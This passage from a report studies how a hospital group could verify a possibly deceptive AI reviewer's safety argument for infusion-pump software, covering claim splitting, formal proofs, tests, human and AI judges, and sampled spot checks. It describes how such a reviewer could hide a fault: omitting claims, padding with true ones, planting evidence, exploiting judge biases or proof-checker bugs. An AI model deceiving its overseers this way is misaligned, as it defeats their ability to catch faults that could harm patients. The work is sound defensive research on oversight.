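A claim can also become so short that it no longer identifies what it is about. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text that wrongly credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with an athletics medal from 1986. If a program extracts the claim "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships", a document about another Ann Jansson may seem to confirm it. The pump review has the same problem if the group owns two models. An engineer who reads only "the alarm sounds within two seconds" may test the wrong model and confirm a false claim.

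Too much context makes a claim harder to check. If the claim also gives Jansson's date of birth and her club, the checker has to confirm those details too, and many documents that mention her medals won't include them. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend adding only enough context to identify what the claim is about, and choosing details that documents are likely to mention.

They also measured what happens when a program adds too much context to a claim. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers, had a model add context to them, and generated evidence that supported the original claim but not one of the extra facts. With a loose instruction to add context, about 13 percent of claims changed from supported to unsupported. The researchers judged that roughly three quarters of those contained unnecessary detail. With a stricter instruction, 4 percent changed, and fewer than half of those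 contained unnecessary detail. These errors matter to the hospital group because a failed check should show which part of the update is faulty. If a claim about morphine limits also mentions the date of the last service, the check may fail because of the date.

A splitter can also drop a detail that the claim needs. Tran, Mai and Le (2026) warn in *CREDENCE* that losing a single name or date can reverse the verdict on a claim. Their system requires every name, date and number in the original text to appear in at least one sub-claim. The pump group could use a similar rule for drug names and dose units, but it wouldn't catch a claim that attaches the right number to the wrong drug.

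### Who does the splitting

The reviewer is the obvious choice to split its own conclusion because it knows the update best, but it is also the system under suspicion. If it wanted to hide the fault in the drug orders, it could leave the network out of the list. Every sub-claim would then be true, and the only deception would be in the step that combines them.

A second model could do the splitting instead. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI answers to veterinary questions, used one model to split passages written by six others. The researchers examined 120 of the splits and found problems in 11. Most were minor, such as a slight shift in meaning or a pronoun that no longer referred to anything, and none of the splits left out or invented a claim. That is encouraging, but the model only had to find the claims in a written passage, not identify everything a pump's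 safety depends on. A second model also offers little protection if it shares the reviewer's aims, as a copy of the reviewer might.

Models also cannot reliably correct their own splits. Tran and colleagues show that when a model separates claims that bundle several assertions, it can introduce new bundled claims. Their system therefore applies fixed grammatical rules first and lets the model revise only once. The rules alone reduced the share of bundled claims by 47 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the test.

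People who use the pumps may notice hazards that neither model lists, such as a nurse pressing the old sequence of buttons out of habit. The group could ask a nurse and an engineer, before they see the reviewer's tree, to list the ways an update might harm a patient. A second model could make a separate list. Any hazard on these lists but not in the tree becomes a new sub-claim or a reason to doubt the combining step.

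### Whether splitting improves accuracy

Results from fact-checking are mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested several checkers on ten datasets that pair about 13,000 claims, mostly written by language models, with documents that might support them. The researchers split each claim into separate facts, typically two to four, and counted it as supported only if the checker accepted every one. GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, to 75.6 percent. For seven specialized checkers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting made checking two to four times as expensive, and the paper advises against it unless it clearly improves accuracy. The paper adds that a checker may still need separate facts to find the right documents, and that separate verdicts show where an error lies.

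In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied when splitting helps. They took 399 rumors posted on Twitter during five breaking news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students judged the sub-claims against news articles and marked the sentences that settled each one. A language model then judged the original rumors with different kinds of help.

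| What the model received with the rumor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, with no split | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence and correct verdicts | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence and a model's own verdicts | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence and no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated and correct verdicts | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated and a model's own verdicts | 0.434 |
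| Sub-claims with all the evidence repeated and no verdicts | 0.581 |

Splitting helped most clearly when each sub-claim had its own evidence and the model was also told which sub-claims were true. Matched evidence alone did not help. The worst result came from repeating all the evidence for each sub-claim and relying on a model's fallible verdicts. The two rows with such verdicts come from a smaller test set, so comparisons with the other rows are rough. On another collection of claims, splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688. On a third, about COVID-19, the drop was small and not statistically significant.

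For the pump update, these results suggest that the engineer who checks the dose limits should get the test results for dose limits rather than the reviewer's whole report. They also suggest that splitting won't help much if the checks on the parts are poor. Stronger models might do better than the ones in these studies, but splitting might also help them less. Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which it helped weak checkers more than strong ones.

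The hospital group's task differs from these tests in two ways. First, nobody in the tests was trying to hide a false claim, so the results don't show whether splitting makes deception harder. Second, fact-checkers usually split a sentence into things it already says. Magomere and colleagues, for instance, require each sub-claim to follow from the original sentence. In a safety argument, the conclusion has to follow from the sub-claims instead. Someone has to know about pumps to realize that batteries and network orders matter, because "The update is safe" doesn't mention either.

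Even for ordinary sentences, researchers lack a general test of whether a split is sound. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 works on fact-checking with formal methods, which are techniques whose results a separate program can verify. They found no accepted criterion that guarantees a split preserves a claim's truth, and they list this as an open problem. Their survey doesn't rule out that such a criterion exists elsewhere or could be developed. They also point out that a split might preserve truth but lose what a reader would infer from the whole.

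In narrow cases, a simple rule guarantees the conclusion. For example, a total is correct if every entry is correct, no entry is missing and the addition is right. No such rule covers the combining step for the pumps, so the group has to check that step as a claim about pumps and patients.

### Weighting claims by harm

Most fact-checking systems give every sub-claim the same weight, whether it concerns the dose of a drug or the year of a study. VetScore, which Kartáč and colleagues built for veterinary answers, gives more weight to claims that could do more harm. A model rates how serious the consequences would be if a claim were false and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to a patient). This rating is close to what this report calls a stake. A separate step checks whether the cited passages support the claim.

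VetScore weights each claim by its harm rating raised to the power of 2.426, then calculates the supported claims' share of the total weight. The researchers chose that exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the weight. A claim rated 5 therefore counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1.

Veterinary students and practitioners rated 4,986 claims, three people to a claim. They agreed less about harm (0.462) than about whether the evidence supported a claim (0.623), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best model's harm ratings correlated at 0.76 with the experts' combined ratings. But models chose 4 most often and 5 too rarely, which is a worrying bias in a system meant to pick out the most dangerous claims.

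An overall score can also hide the claim that matters. If an answer contains twenty supported claims rated 4 and one unsupported claim rated 5, its score is still about 0.92. Kartáč and colleagues suggest that a system could flag any unsupported claim above a chosen level of harm, which would suit the hospital group better. But VetScore covers only the claims that an answer contains, so it would not detect that the reviewer had said nothing about the network.

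Harm ratings work best when a reader could act on each claim separately, as with a list of doses for different animals. The sub-claims about the pumps all support a single decision, and an error in any of them could make that decision wrong, so a low harm rating for any of them would be misleading.

### Judgments that may not split

Some critics doubt that hard judgments can be divided at all. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described to Christiano a group of assistants who each work for one day, know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. They could carry out the steps of a larger program, as people can follow rules for moving symbols without knowing what the symbols mean. But then none of them would understand what the program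 was doing, and their good intentions would not affect whether it did good or harm.

Christiano replied that the proposal relied on combining the parts without creating pressure toward harmful goals, and never assumed that safe parts were enough to make a system safe. As for understanding, Christiano argued that people can divide up any knowledge they can write down formally, including calculus. On this view, intuition mostly helps an expert reach the conclusions of formal reasoning faster. Christiano believed that experiments could settle the disagreement, and suggested looking for simple tasks on which the two sides expected different results.

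Other critics argued that some work requires one person to hold a great deal in mind at once. A scientist may need a week to absorb what others have found before adding anything new. If each worker had only a week, all of them might spend it catching up. Christiano proposed spreading the knowledge across many workers so that nobody had to absorb all of it, but he acknowledged that it was an open question whether this would work.

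The need for flashes of insight may be less of an obstacle. Christiano suggested that workers could replace insight by searching through many proposed solutions, if they could evaluate each one safely. But a powerful search may find a proposal that the evaluators wrongly accept. The hospital group can skip the search because its reviewer has already proposed an answer, but it faces the same danger if the reviewer chose its argument to persuade.

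Skills that come from long practice are harder to divide. Christiano accepted that an expert may have learned a skill that works only when they see the whole case, and that dividing the work into small tasks could not recover that skill unless it was learned again from scratch. An experienced nurse might look at the new alarm screen and sense that colleagues will start to ignore it, without being able to explain why. The group can still put "nurses will respond to the new alarms" into the tree as a single claim and test it by watching nurses use the pumps in a mock ward, but checking the volume, color and wording separately is unlikely to give the answer.

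Yudkowsky also pointed out that it is easier to check that a program does its job than that it does nothing else. A program might solve every Rubik's Cube it receives while manipulating the computer's memory to send out phone signals. Christiano hoped that a more capable overseer with access to a system's inner workings could detect such side effects, but called this a hard problem.

The pump tree has the same gap, since its five sub-claims all concern things the pumps are supposed to do. If the group has the code for both versions, it can narrow the gap by listing every line that differs and checking that each falls under at least one sub-claim. The change to the network orders would then show up as lines that no sub-claim covers. Covering every changed line would still not prove the combining step, because a changed line can also affect how unchanged code behaves.

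## Checking a single claim

Once the hospital group has its tree, it has to find out whether each claim is true. There are five main kinds of check, and each requires the group to take something on trust.

| Check | Example on the pumps | What it can miss | What the group must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer verifies that the software never requests a rate above the limit in its dose table | Anything outside the formal statement, such as a wrong number in the table | The checking program and the statement |
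| Test | An engineer enters rates above the morphine limit on a real pump | Settings that nobody tried | The instruments, and that other pumps behave like the tested one |
| Source | A pharmacist compares the dose table with a published reference | Errors in the reference | The reference, and the way the group obtained it |
| Human judgment | A nurse decides whether a new alarm message is clear | Missing evidence and subtle errors | The nurse's skill and attention, and the evidence the nurse saw |
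| AI judgment | A second model reads the reviewer's argument | Errors that both models make | The second model's ability and aims |

The order, from least trust to most, is only rough. A careful expert may catch more than a badly designed test.

### Formal proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively, usually by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use the program Lean for this work, and a small part of it, the kernel, makes the final check. The proof can come from an untrusted AI system, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses AI in this way to prove that cryptographic software is correct.

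The strongest example so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. Alpöge admitted he had not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt said no human yet understood the proof.

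Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes what they checked. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved in that file was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written in different languages, then accepted the proof.

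People therefore had to trust only the checking programs and the statement, and could ignore the motives and abilities of whoever wrote the 17 million lines. The kernel also checked how the steps fit together, which the group finds the hardest part of the pump review to check.

Checking programs can have bugs, though. In July 2026, someone published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, as saying that this will "keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting such bugs. AI can also help find them, and the release notes from Lean (2026) describe another kernel bug, fixed on July 22, that a researcher found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof came with formal proofs that they could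 not accept a false proof.

The statement can also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that for any n of at least 3, no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice the mistake in this two-line statement, but a draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The post also notes that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

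A formal proof may also differ from the explanation people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT turned it into a Lean proof with the correct factors, so Lean accepted the proof even though the original argument was wrong.

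They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one step, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). But the written paper may include steps that no computer has checked. If the pump reviewer supplies a formal proof and a readable explanation, the explanation may have the same problem.

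### Why most safety conclusions have no formal statement

Some claims about software are exact enough to prove. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI system that converted zlib, a file-compression program, into Lean. The system proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Someone could probably prove the similar claim that the pump software never requests a rate above the limit in its dose table.

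Mathematicians agreed on the exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it, but there is no agreed mathematical definition of a safe pump. To state "Installing version 5 will not injure any patient" formally, the group would need exact definitions of an injury, a worn motor and a tired nurse's response to an alarm. The group could write a mathematical model of a hospital ward and prove the claim for that model, but someone would still have to judge whether real wards behave like it.

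An AI system could write the missing statements as well as the proofs. In Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026), a system that does both produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing pieces of software and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. This is a good way to look for faults, but a dishonest pump reviewer that writes its own statements can choose ones that are true but irrelevant.

### Running a test

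An engineer can test a real pump without a mathematical model. But if the pump rejects one excessive rate of morphine, the test shows only that the rate limit works for that setting on that pump. The AI system that converted zlib ran the program's standard tests before proving anything, and the new version passed them all. Those tests covered a limited number of files, while the proof covered every file below the size limit.

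The catch rate depends on how often a fault occurs. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 1,000 combinations of drug, rate and patient weight. An engineer who tries 100 random combinations has a 10 percent chance of finding it. The engineer would have to try about 2,230 to reach the 89 percent catch rate that a 100-point claim needs. A computer connected to the pump might do that overnight.

Testing random settings won't reveal a fault that depends on something the engineer never varies. The software might behave correctly only for its first 30 days, or only in the maintenance mode engineers use for testing. Accidental faults can also depend on such conditions, but someone hiding a fault would choose the condition deliberately. The group can make hiding a fault harder by testing pumps in their normal mode and moving their clocks forward.

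### Looking up a source

Some claims depend on what a document says. For example, a pharmacist can check the morphine limit in the pump's dose table against a published reference in a minute or two, and is unlikely to make a mistake.

Kekatos and colleagues cite research showing that professional fact-checkers similarly compare a claim with a network of accepted sources instead of directly with the world. The fact-checkers' code of principles requires them to describe their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. Automated checkers often give little more than a verdict, so their confident mistakes look the same as their correct answers. Kekatos and colleagues want each verdict to come with a "warrant", a separate record of what the check established and on what grounds. For the morphine limit, the record could include the edition and page of the reference, and the fact that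 the limit applies to only one concentration of the drug.

Checking a claim against a source cannot show that the source is right. A deceiver could also tamper with the source, and researchers have misled automated fact-checkers by planting false evidence. The pharmacist should therefore use the hospital's own copy of the reference, not a link or excerpt supplied by the reviewer.

### Human judgment

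Many claims can't be settled by a proof, a test or a document, so someone has to weigh the evidence. In 2020, Ought studied how well people do this when each sees only one step of an argument.

An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a tree of sub-claims supporting the main claim and backed each sub-claim with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. The analysis covered 49 of these trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones.

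The judges saw a single step without the rest of the tree. Some saw a sub-claim with its quotations and estimated how likely the sub-claim was to be true. Others judged the combining step by estimating how likely the main claim was to be true if all its sub-claims were. The trees had 4.2 steps on average, and each step received about 7.5 judgments. Other judges rated the main claim with no argument (depth zero) or with only quotations (depth one), for comparison with the full trees (depth two).

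Ought accepted a main claim only if every step passed. Judges often disagreed about a step, so the researchers had to decide how many doubters were enough to fail it. They chose the settings after seeing the results, looking for those that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims that are accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80 percent.

| Depth and settings | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
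|---|---|---|---|
| Depth one, settings fitted afterwards | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth two, settings fitted afterwards | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth two, a step passes if the 25th percentile of its judgments is above 50 percent | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth two, a step passes if the median judgment is above 75 percent | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The arguments helped. Without an argument, the judges did no better than chance, and their median estimate was 50 percent for both true and false claims. At depth two with the fitted settings, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, a catch rate of 96 percent, which would be enough even for a 100-point claim.

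That figure is too favorable, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the correct answers. Under either of the other two settings in the table, four in ten accepted claims were false. The chosen settings also relied on almost the most skeptical judge of each step, and they rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. A hospital group that used them would reject most sound updates. Ought said the results don't show whether depth two was really better than depth one.

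The researchers then looked at nine false claims that had passed under a looser setting. In eight, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim said the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims said that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Together they seemed sufficient, but none said that the reviewer was glad to see the politics spread. The reviewer was actually glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation can show that something is absent.

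The hospital group's judges could make the same mistake with the step that combines the sub-claims about the pumps, and not notice that none of those sub-claims mentions the network. Ought proposed letting critics explain their objections in their own words, but had not yet tried it.

Later research suggests this could help, depending on which side the AI takes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews several studies. In one from 2022, model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In a 2024 study of fact-checking, a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Human advisers can mislead in a similar way. In a 2023 study, people questioned an adviser who was arguing for an assigned answer, and many of the questioners' errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant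 evidence.

### Questioning a model as an interactive proof

Zhang and colleagues propose a way for a person to question a model without trusting its answers. They borrow the interactive proof from computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. The verifier asks for details and checks them. In their method, the model is the prover and the person is the verifier.

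Two numbers describe each check. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, and let h be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. The check catches a false claim with probability at least h(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − h(1 − q).

Suppose the model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. Redoing the multiplication by hand is slow and error-prone, but the person can draw a random column of 0s and 1s, multiply it by B and then by A, and compare the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, however the model chose C, so q is 0.5. If the person gets the arithmetic right 99 percent of the time, a wrong answer passes with probability at most 0.505. Five checks with fresh random columns reduce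 that limit to about 0.03.

The person decides beforehand how much risk of accepting a false claim to tolerate, say 5 percent. A running score starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by that check's bound, here 0.505. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 20 (1 divided by 5 percent), which takes five checks here. They reject it if any check fails or time runs out. The 5 percent limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.

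In the researchers' version of this example, a person who multiplies the tables directly makes a mistake 6.2 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent target that the five small checks meet. The small checks also accept a correct answer at least 91 percent of the time if an honest model answers each question adequately 99 percent of the time. These rates are assumptions, and direct multiplication would also meet both targets if it were half as demanding.

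More checks, like finer splitting of a conclusion, create more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that has to satisfy 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If only one requirement fails, a requirement picked at random will be the failed one 1 time in 100. A person who checks correctly 90 percent of the time would need 332 passed checks to meet the 5 percent limit, and would very likely make a mistake while doing them.

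The method works only when the task supplies a value for q. An engineer can draw rows at random from the pump's dose table and compare them with a reference. The claim that "nurses will respond to the new alarms" has no similar set of items to sample, and an open conversation about it provides no bound. It is also hard to establish h, because its value has to hold even if the model gives accurate answers in a deliberately confusing form. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people.

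### Judgment by another AI

Asking a second model whether a claim is true is the easiest check to run, but the group has to trust the answer almost completely. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which AI judges mostly agreed with people but favored answers because of their position, their length or because the judge had written them. A deceptive reviewer could exploit these biases.

In one set of simulations, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 questioned it and decided whether to accept each answer. Haiku accepted 12, so it caught 94 percent. When Sonnet also knew that it was facing a smaller model and had to keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18 and caught 91 percent, though the difference could be due to chance.

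The results were worse on harder questions. When Sonnet answered the science questions normally, Haiku accepted 15 percent of its wrong first answers unchanged, compared with 67 percent of its right ones. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same questions. Gemini accepted 37 percent of the wrong answers and 74 percent of the right ones. Newer models would probably do better, but they may have the same trouble with questions at the limit of their abilities. The hospital group should measure a checker's catch rate on claims as hard as the ones it will judge.

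AI is safer to use when something other than the AI makes the final check. For example, a second model can suggest that a pump might mix up two patients' orders, and an engineer can then try to cause the mix-up. If the suggestion is wrong, the engineer has lost an afternoon of work.

### Checkers that fail together

Adding a second and third checker to a weak one helps only if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose three AI checkers each catch 80 percent of false claims and accept every true one. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a false claim is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

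Now suppose the three share much of their training, and all of them miss the same 15 percent of false claims. Each independently misses about 6 percent of the remaining false claims, so each still catches 80 percent overall.

| Number of checkers | Catch rate with independent failures | Catch rate with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Two | 96 percent | 84.7 percent |
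| Three | 99.2 percent | 85.0 percent |

With the shared blind spot, no number of checkers can raise the catch rate above 85 percent, which is too low for a 100-point claim. Their agreement is also much weaker evidence than it seems. If 1 in 10 claims is false, a claim that one checker accepts has a 1 in 46 chance of being false. When three checkers accept it, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,100 if they are independent, but only to 1 in 61 if they share the blind spot.

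The group can tell these cases apart by planting 100 false claims and counting how many both checkers miss, but not by testing each checker alone. Both would miss about 4 if they were independent, and about 15 if they had the shared blind spot. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because of such shared blind spots. The paper's argument is economic and doesn't establish how much current models' errors overlap. The danger is clearest with copies of the same model, which probably share most of their blind spots.

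Checkers that are unlikely to fail together by accident may still fail together against deliberate deception. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But in July 2026, the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past both Lean and Nanoda, a separately written checker. The two programs had different bugs, and the release notes from Lean (2026) explain that a single false proof can exploit both.

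Deception is harder when the checks are of different kinds. To hide a broken dose limit from both an engineer testing the pump and a programmer reading the code, the reviewer would need a fault that doesn't show up in the test and looks harmless in the code. The engineer should record the test result before seeing anyone else's verdict, because they may try fewer settings if they already know that two models approved the dose limits.

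## Choosing which claims to check, and how many

The hospital group may not have time to check every claim. Suppose the reviewer splits the argument for the pump update into 200 claims, one of which is false, and the engineers have time to check 20. Assume for now that their checks are perfect and that they choose claims at random. They then have a 20 in 200, or 10 percent, chance of catching the false claim.

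A claim that carries 100 points needs a catch rate of 89 percent, so the engineers would have to check 179 of the 200 claims. If each check catches only 90 percent of false claims, they would have to check 199. If each check has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim, engineers who make 179 checks would reject a sound update about 83 percent of the time.

The number of checks falls quickly as the number of false claims rises.

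| False claims among the 200 | Random checks needed to catch at least one 89 percent of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 179 |
| 2 | 135 |
| 5 | 72 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 21 |

With weakest-link stakes, a deceiver needs only one false claim, so the first row is the one that matters for the pumps.

Spot checks work much better when stakes are additive. Suppose the 200 claims are separate cost estimates in a budget, each worth half a point. A lie about one estimate gains the reviewer so little that a 4 percent chance of being caught deters it, which takes only 8 random checks. Telling more lies doesn't help. Ten lies would gain the reviewer 5 points, and deterring them would take a 29 percent chance of being caught, but the same 8 checks would catch at least one of them 34 percent of the time. As before, this assumes the group stops relying on the reviewer altogether after catching one lie.

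If the estimates differ in size, the group can check each one with a probability equal to its required catch rate, S/(S + V), with V still at 12 points. For a budget with one item of 50 points and a hundred items of half a point, the group would check the large item 81 percent of the time and each small one 4 percent of the time, or about five checks on average. If the group decides independently whether to check each item, no combination of lies is worth telling. However, these probabilities are chosen only to deter lying. The group would skip the largest item about one time in five, and would then miss an honest mistake there.

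### What a passed check is worth

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, ask how far someone should trust a document after some of its claims pass a check. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the document is reliable, and let q be the probability that an unreliable document passes. A reliable document always passes if the checks are perfect, so the probability that a document that passes is reliable is

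p / (p + (1 − p)q).

In the pump example, q is 0.9. An engineer who initially thought the update was equally likely to be safe or unsafe would be only 53 percent confident that it was safe after 20 claims had passed.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents they assembled from a fact-checking dataset, with labels showing which claims had support. They put two unsupported claims in each bad document and checked five random claims from each document. When the documents had 10 claims, bad ones passed 22 percent of the time, and a document that passed had an 82 percent chance of being reliable. When they added supported claims until each document had 80, bad ones passed 88 percent of the time, and a document that passed had only a 53 percent chance of being reliable.

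A dishonest reviewer could use this by padding its argument with true claims about screen colors and menu names. To keep the chance of reliability at 80 percent in the same setting, someone would have to check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. Bańka and Chudziak recommend increasing the number of checks as the number of claims grows or limiting the document's length. The hospital group can also remove any claim that the conclusion doesn't need before it draws its sample. The simulations used perfect checks and documents built for the purpose, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show how errors are distributed in real AI reports.

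### Random and targeted checks

Engineers usually have some idea which claims are likely to be wrong, and checking those claims can help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs where researchers had planted errors. When the reviewer could look up only one line, it chose the faulty one 32 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a random choice. But the researchers had not placed the errors to evade the reviewer, whereas a deceiver that knows which claims engineers find suspicious can lie about a different one.

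Confidence scores have a similar weakness. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a system that proposes a long series of decisions, each with a score for how reliable it seems. The scores help determine which decisions to audit, to keep errors below a target level with as few audits as possible. The guarantee is unusually strong because it holds however the scores and errors are distributed. But it limits errors over a long series, so a target of 1 percent would permit the lie about the pumps, since one false claim in 200 is an error rate of only half a percent.

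Choosing some of the checks at random limits what a deceiver can gain from knowing how engineers usually pick claims. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends that AI developers do this when they audit how well their staff understand research done by AI. Auditors can choose work that is important or novel, or that shows signs that no person reviewed it, but they should choose a portion at random or by sampling from every part of the organization. The paper's stated reason is to track trends, but a random portion also means that a liar can't be sure any particular claim will go unchecked.

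Zhang and colleagues' guarantee still holds when a person follows hunches and chooses questions based on the conversation, provided that each round includes a random check with a probability fixed in advance. Following hunches still takes time that could go to random checks. If the engineers use 10 of their 20 checks on suspicious claims and 10 on random ones from the remaining 190, a lie they don't suspect has about a 5 percent chance of being caught, roughly half the chance it would have if all 20 checks were random.

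### Proofs in which one error spreads

The last row of the table suggests another approach. If a false conclusion forced a tenth of the steps to be false, about 20 checks would be enough, and the number would hardly grow with the length of the argument. Computer scientists have known how to do this for mathematical computations since the 1990s, using probabilistically checkable proofs. The proof's author rewrites it so that any error spreads over a constant share of it, and the checker reads only a few random places.

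The rewriting uses an error-correcting code, which turns a message into a longer string so that any two different messages produce strings that differ in many places. Suppose a computation has 200 intermediate results. The author finds a polynomial, an expression built from powers of x up to x¹⁹⁹, whose values at x = 1, 2, ..., 200 are those results, and then writes down its values at 2,000 points. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 199 points, so changing one of the 200 results changes at least 1,801 of the 2,000 values.

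The code spreads a change, but the checker can't tell from it which version is correct. So the author also turns the rules of the computation, such as "the third result is the sum of the first two", into equations between polynomials. If every step follows the rules, the equations hold everywhere. If any step breaks a rule, an equation fails at most points, so a checker who tries a few random points will probably find a failure. The checker also has to test whether the written values come close to fitting a polynomial, because a cheat could write down values that don't.

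Like a Lean proof, a probabilistically checkable proof covers how the steps fit together, but its reader does much less work and accepts a small, known chance of missing an error.

### When the steps are judgments

The equations exist only because each step follows a known rule, but no rule determines whether a nurse will find a new alarm message clear. Researchers represent such a judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns answers without showing how it reached them. An oracle can also stand for an AI model or a large database.

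Suppose the case for the update rests on 200 answers from nurses, and the reviewer changes answer 137 from "unclear" to "clear". It then works out everything that follows from the false answer and encodes the result. Every equation holds, because the reviewer did the computation correctly for a different set of answers. The only way to find the lie is to ask the nurse question 137 again, and a random check of 20 answers has a 10 percent chance of including that question.

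A better encoding cannot remove this problem in general. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that such protocols cannot work for every computation that uses an oracle. Roughly, if the output depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the checker has to check them all. This worst case applies to arguments with weakest-link stakes.

Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by having a second AI argue against the first, but that requires one of the two to be truthful. Chen and colleagues instead use a single AI and restrict the kind of computation. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small share, ε, of the oracle's answers change. With ε = 0.1, the output stays the same even if any tenth of the answers are wrong.

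Robustness restores the last row of the table. If the reviewer's conclusion is false, more than a share ε of the answers supporting it must be false, since fewer could not have changed the output. In the simplest of their protocols for this setting, the check has four steps:

1. The reviewer carries out the whole computation and records every question and answer.
2. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it cannot change the record later without being found out.
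3. It proves, by a method related to probabilistically checkable proofs, that a record with this fingerprint leads to the stated conclusion.
4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, has the reviewer reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. One wrong answer is enough to reject the conclusion.

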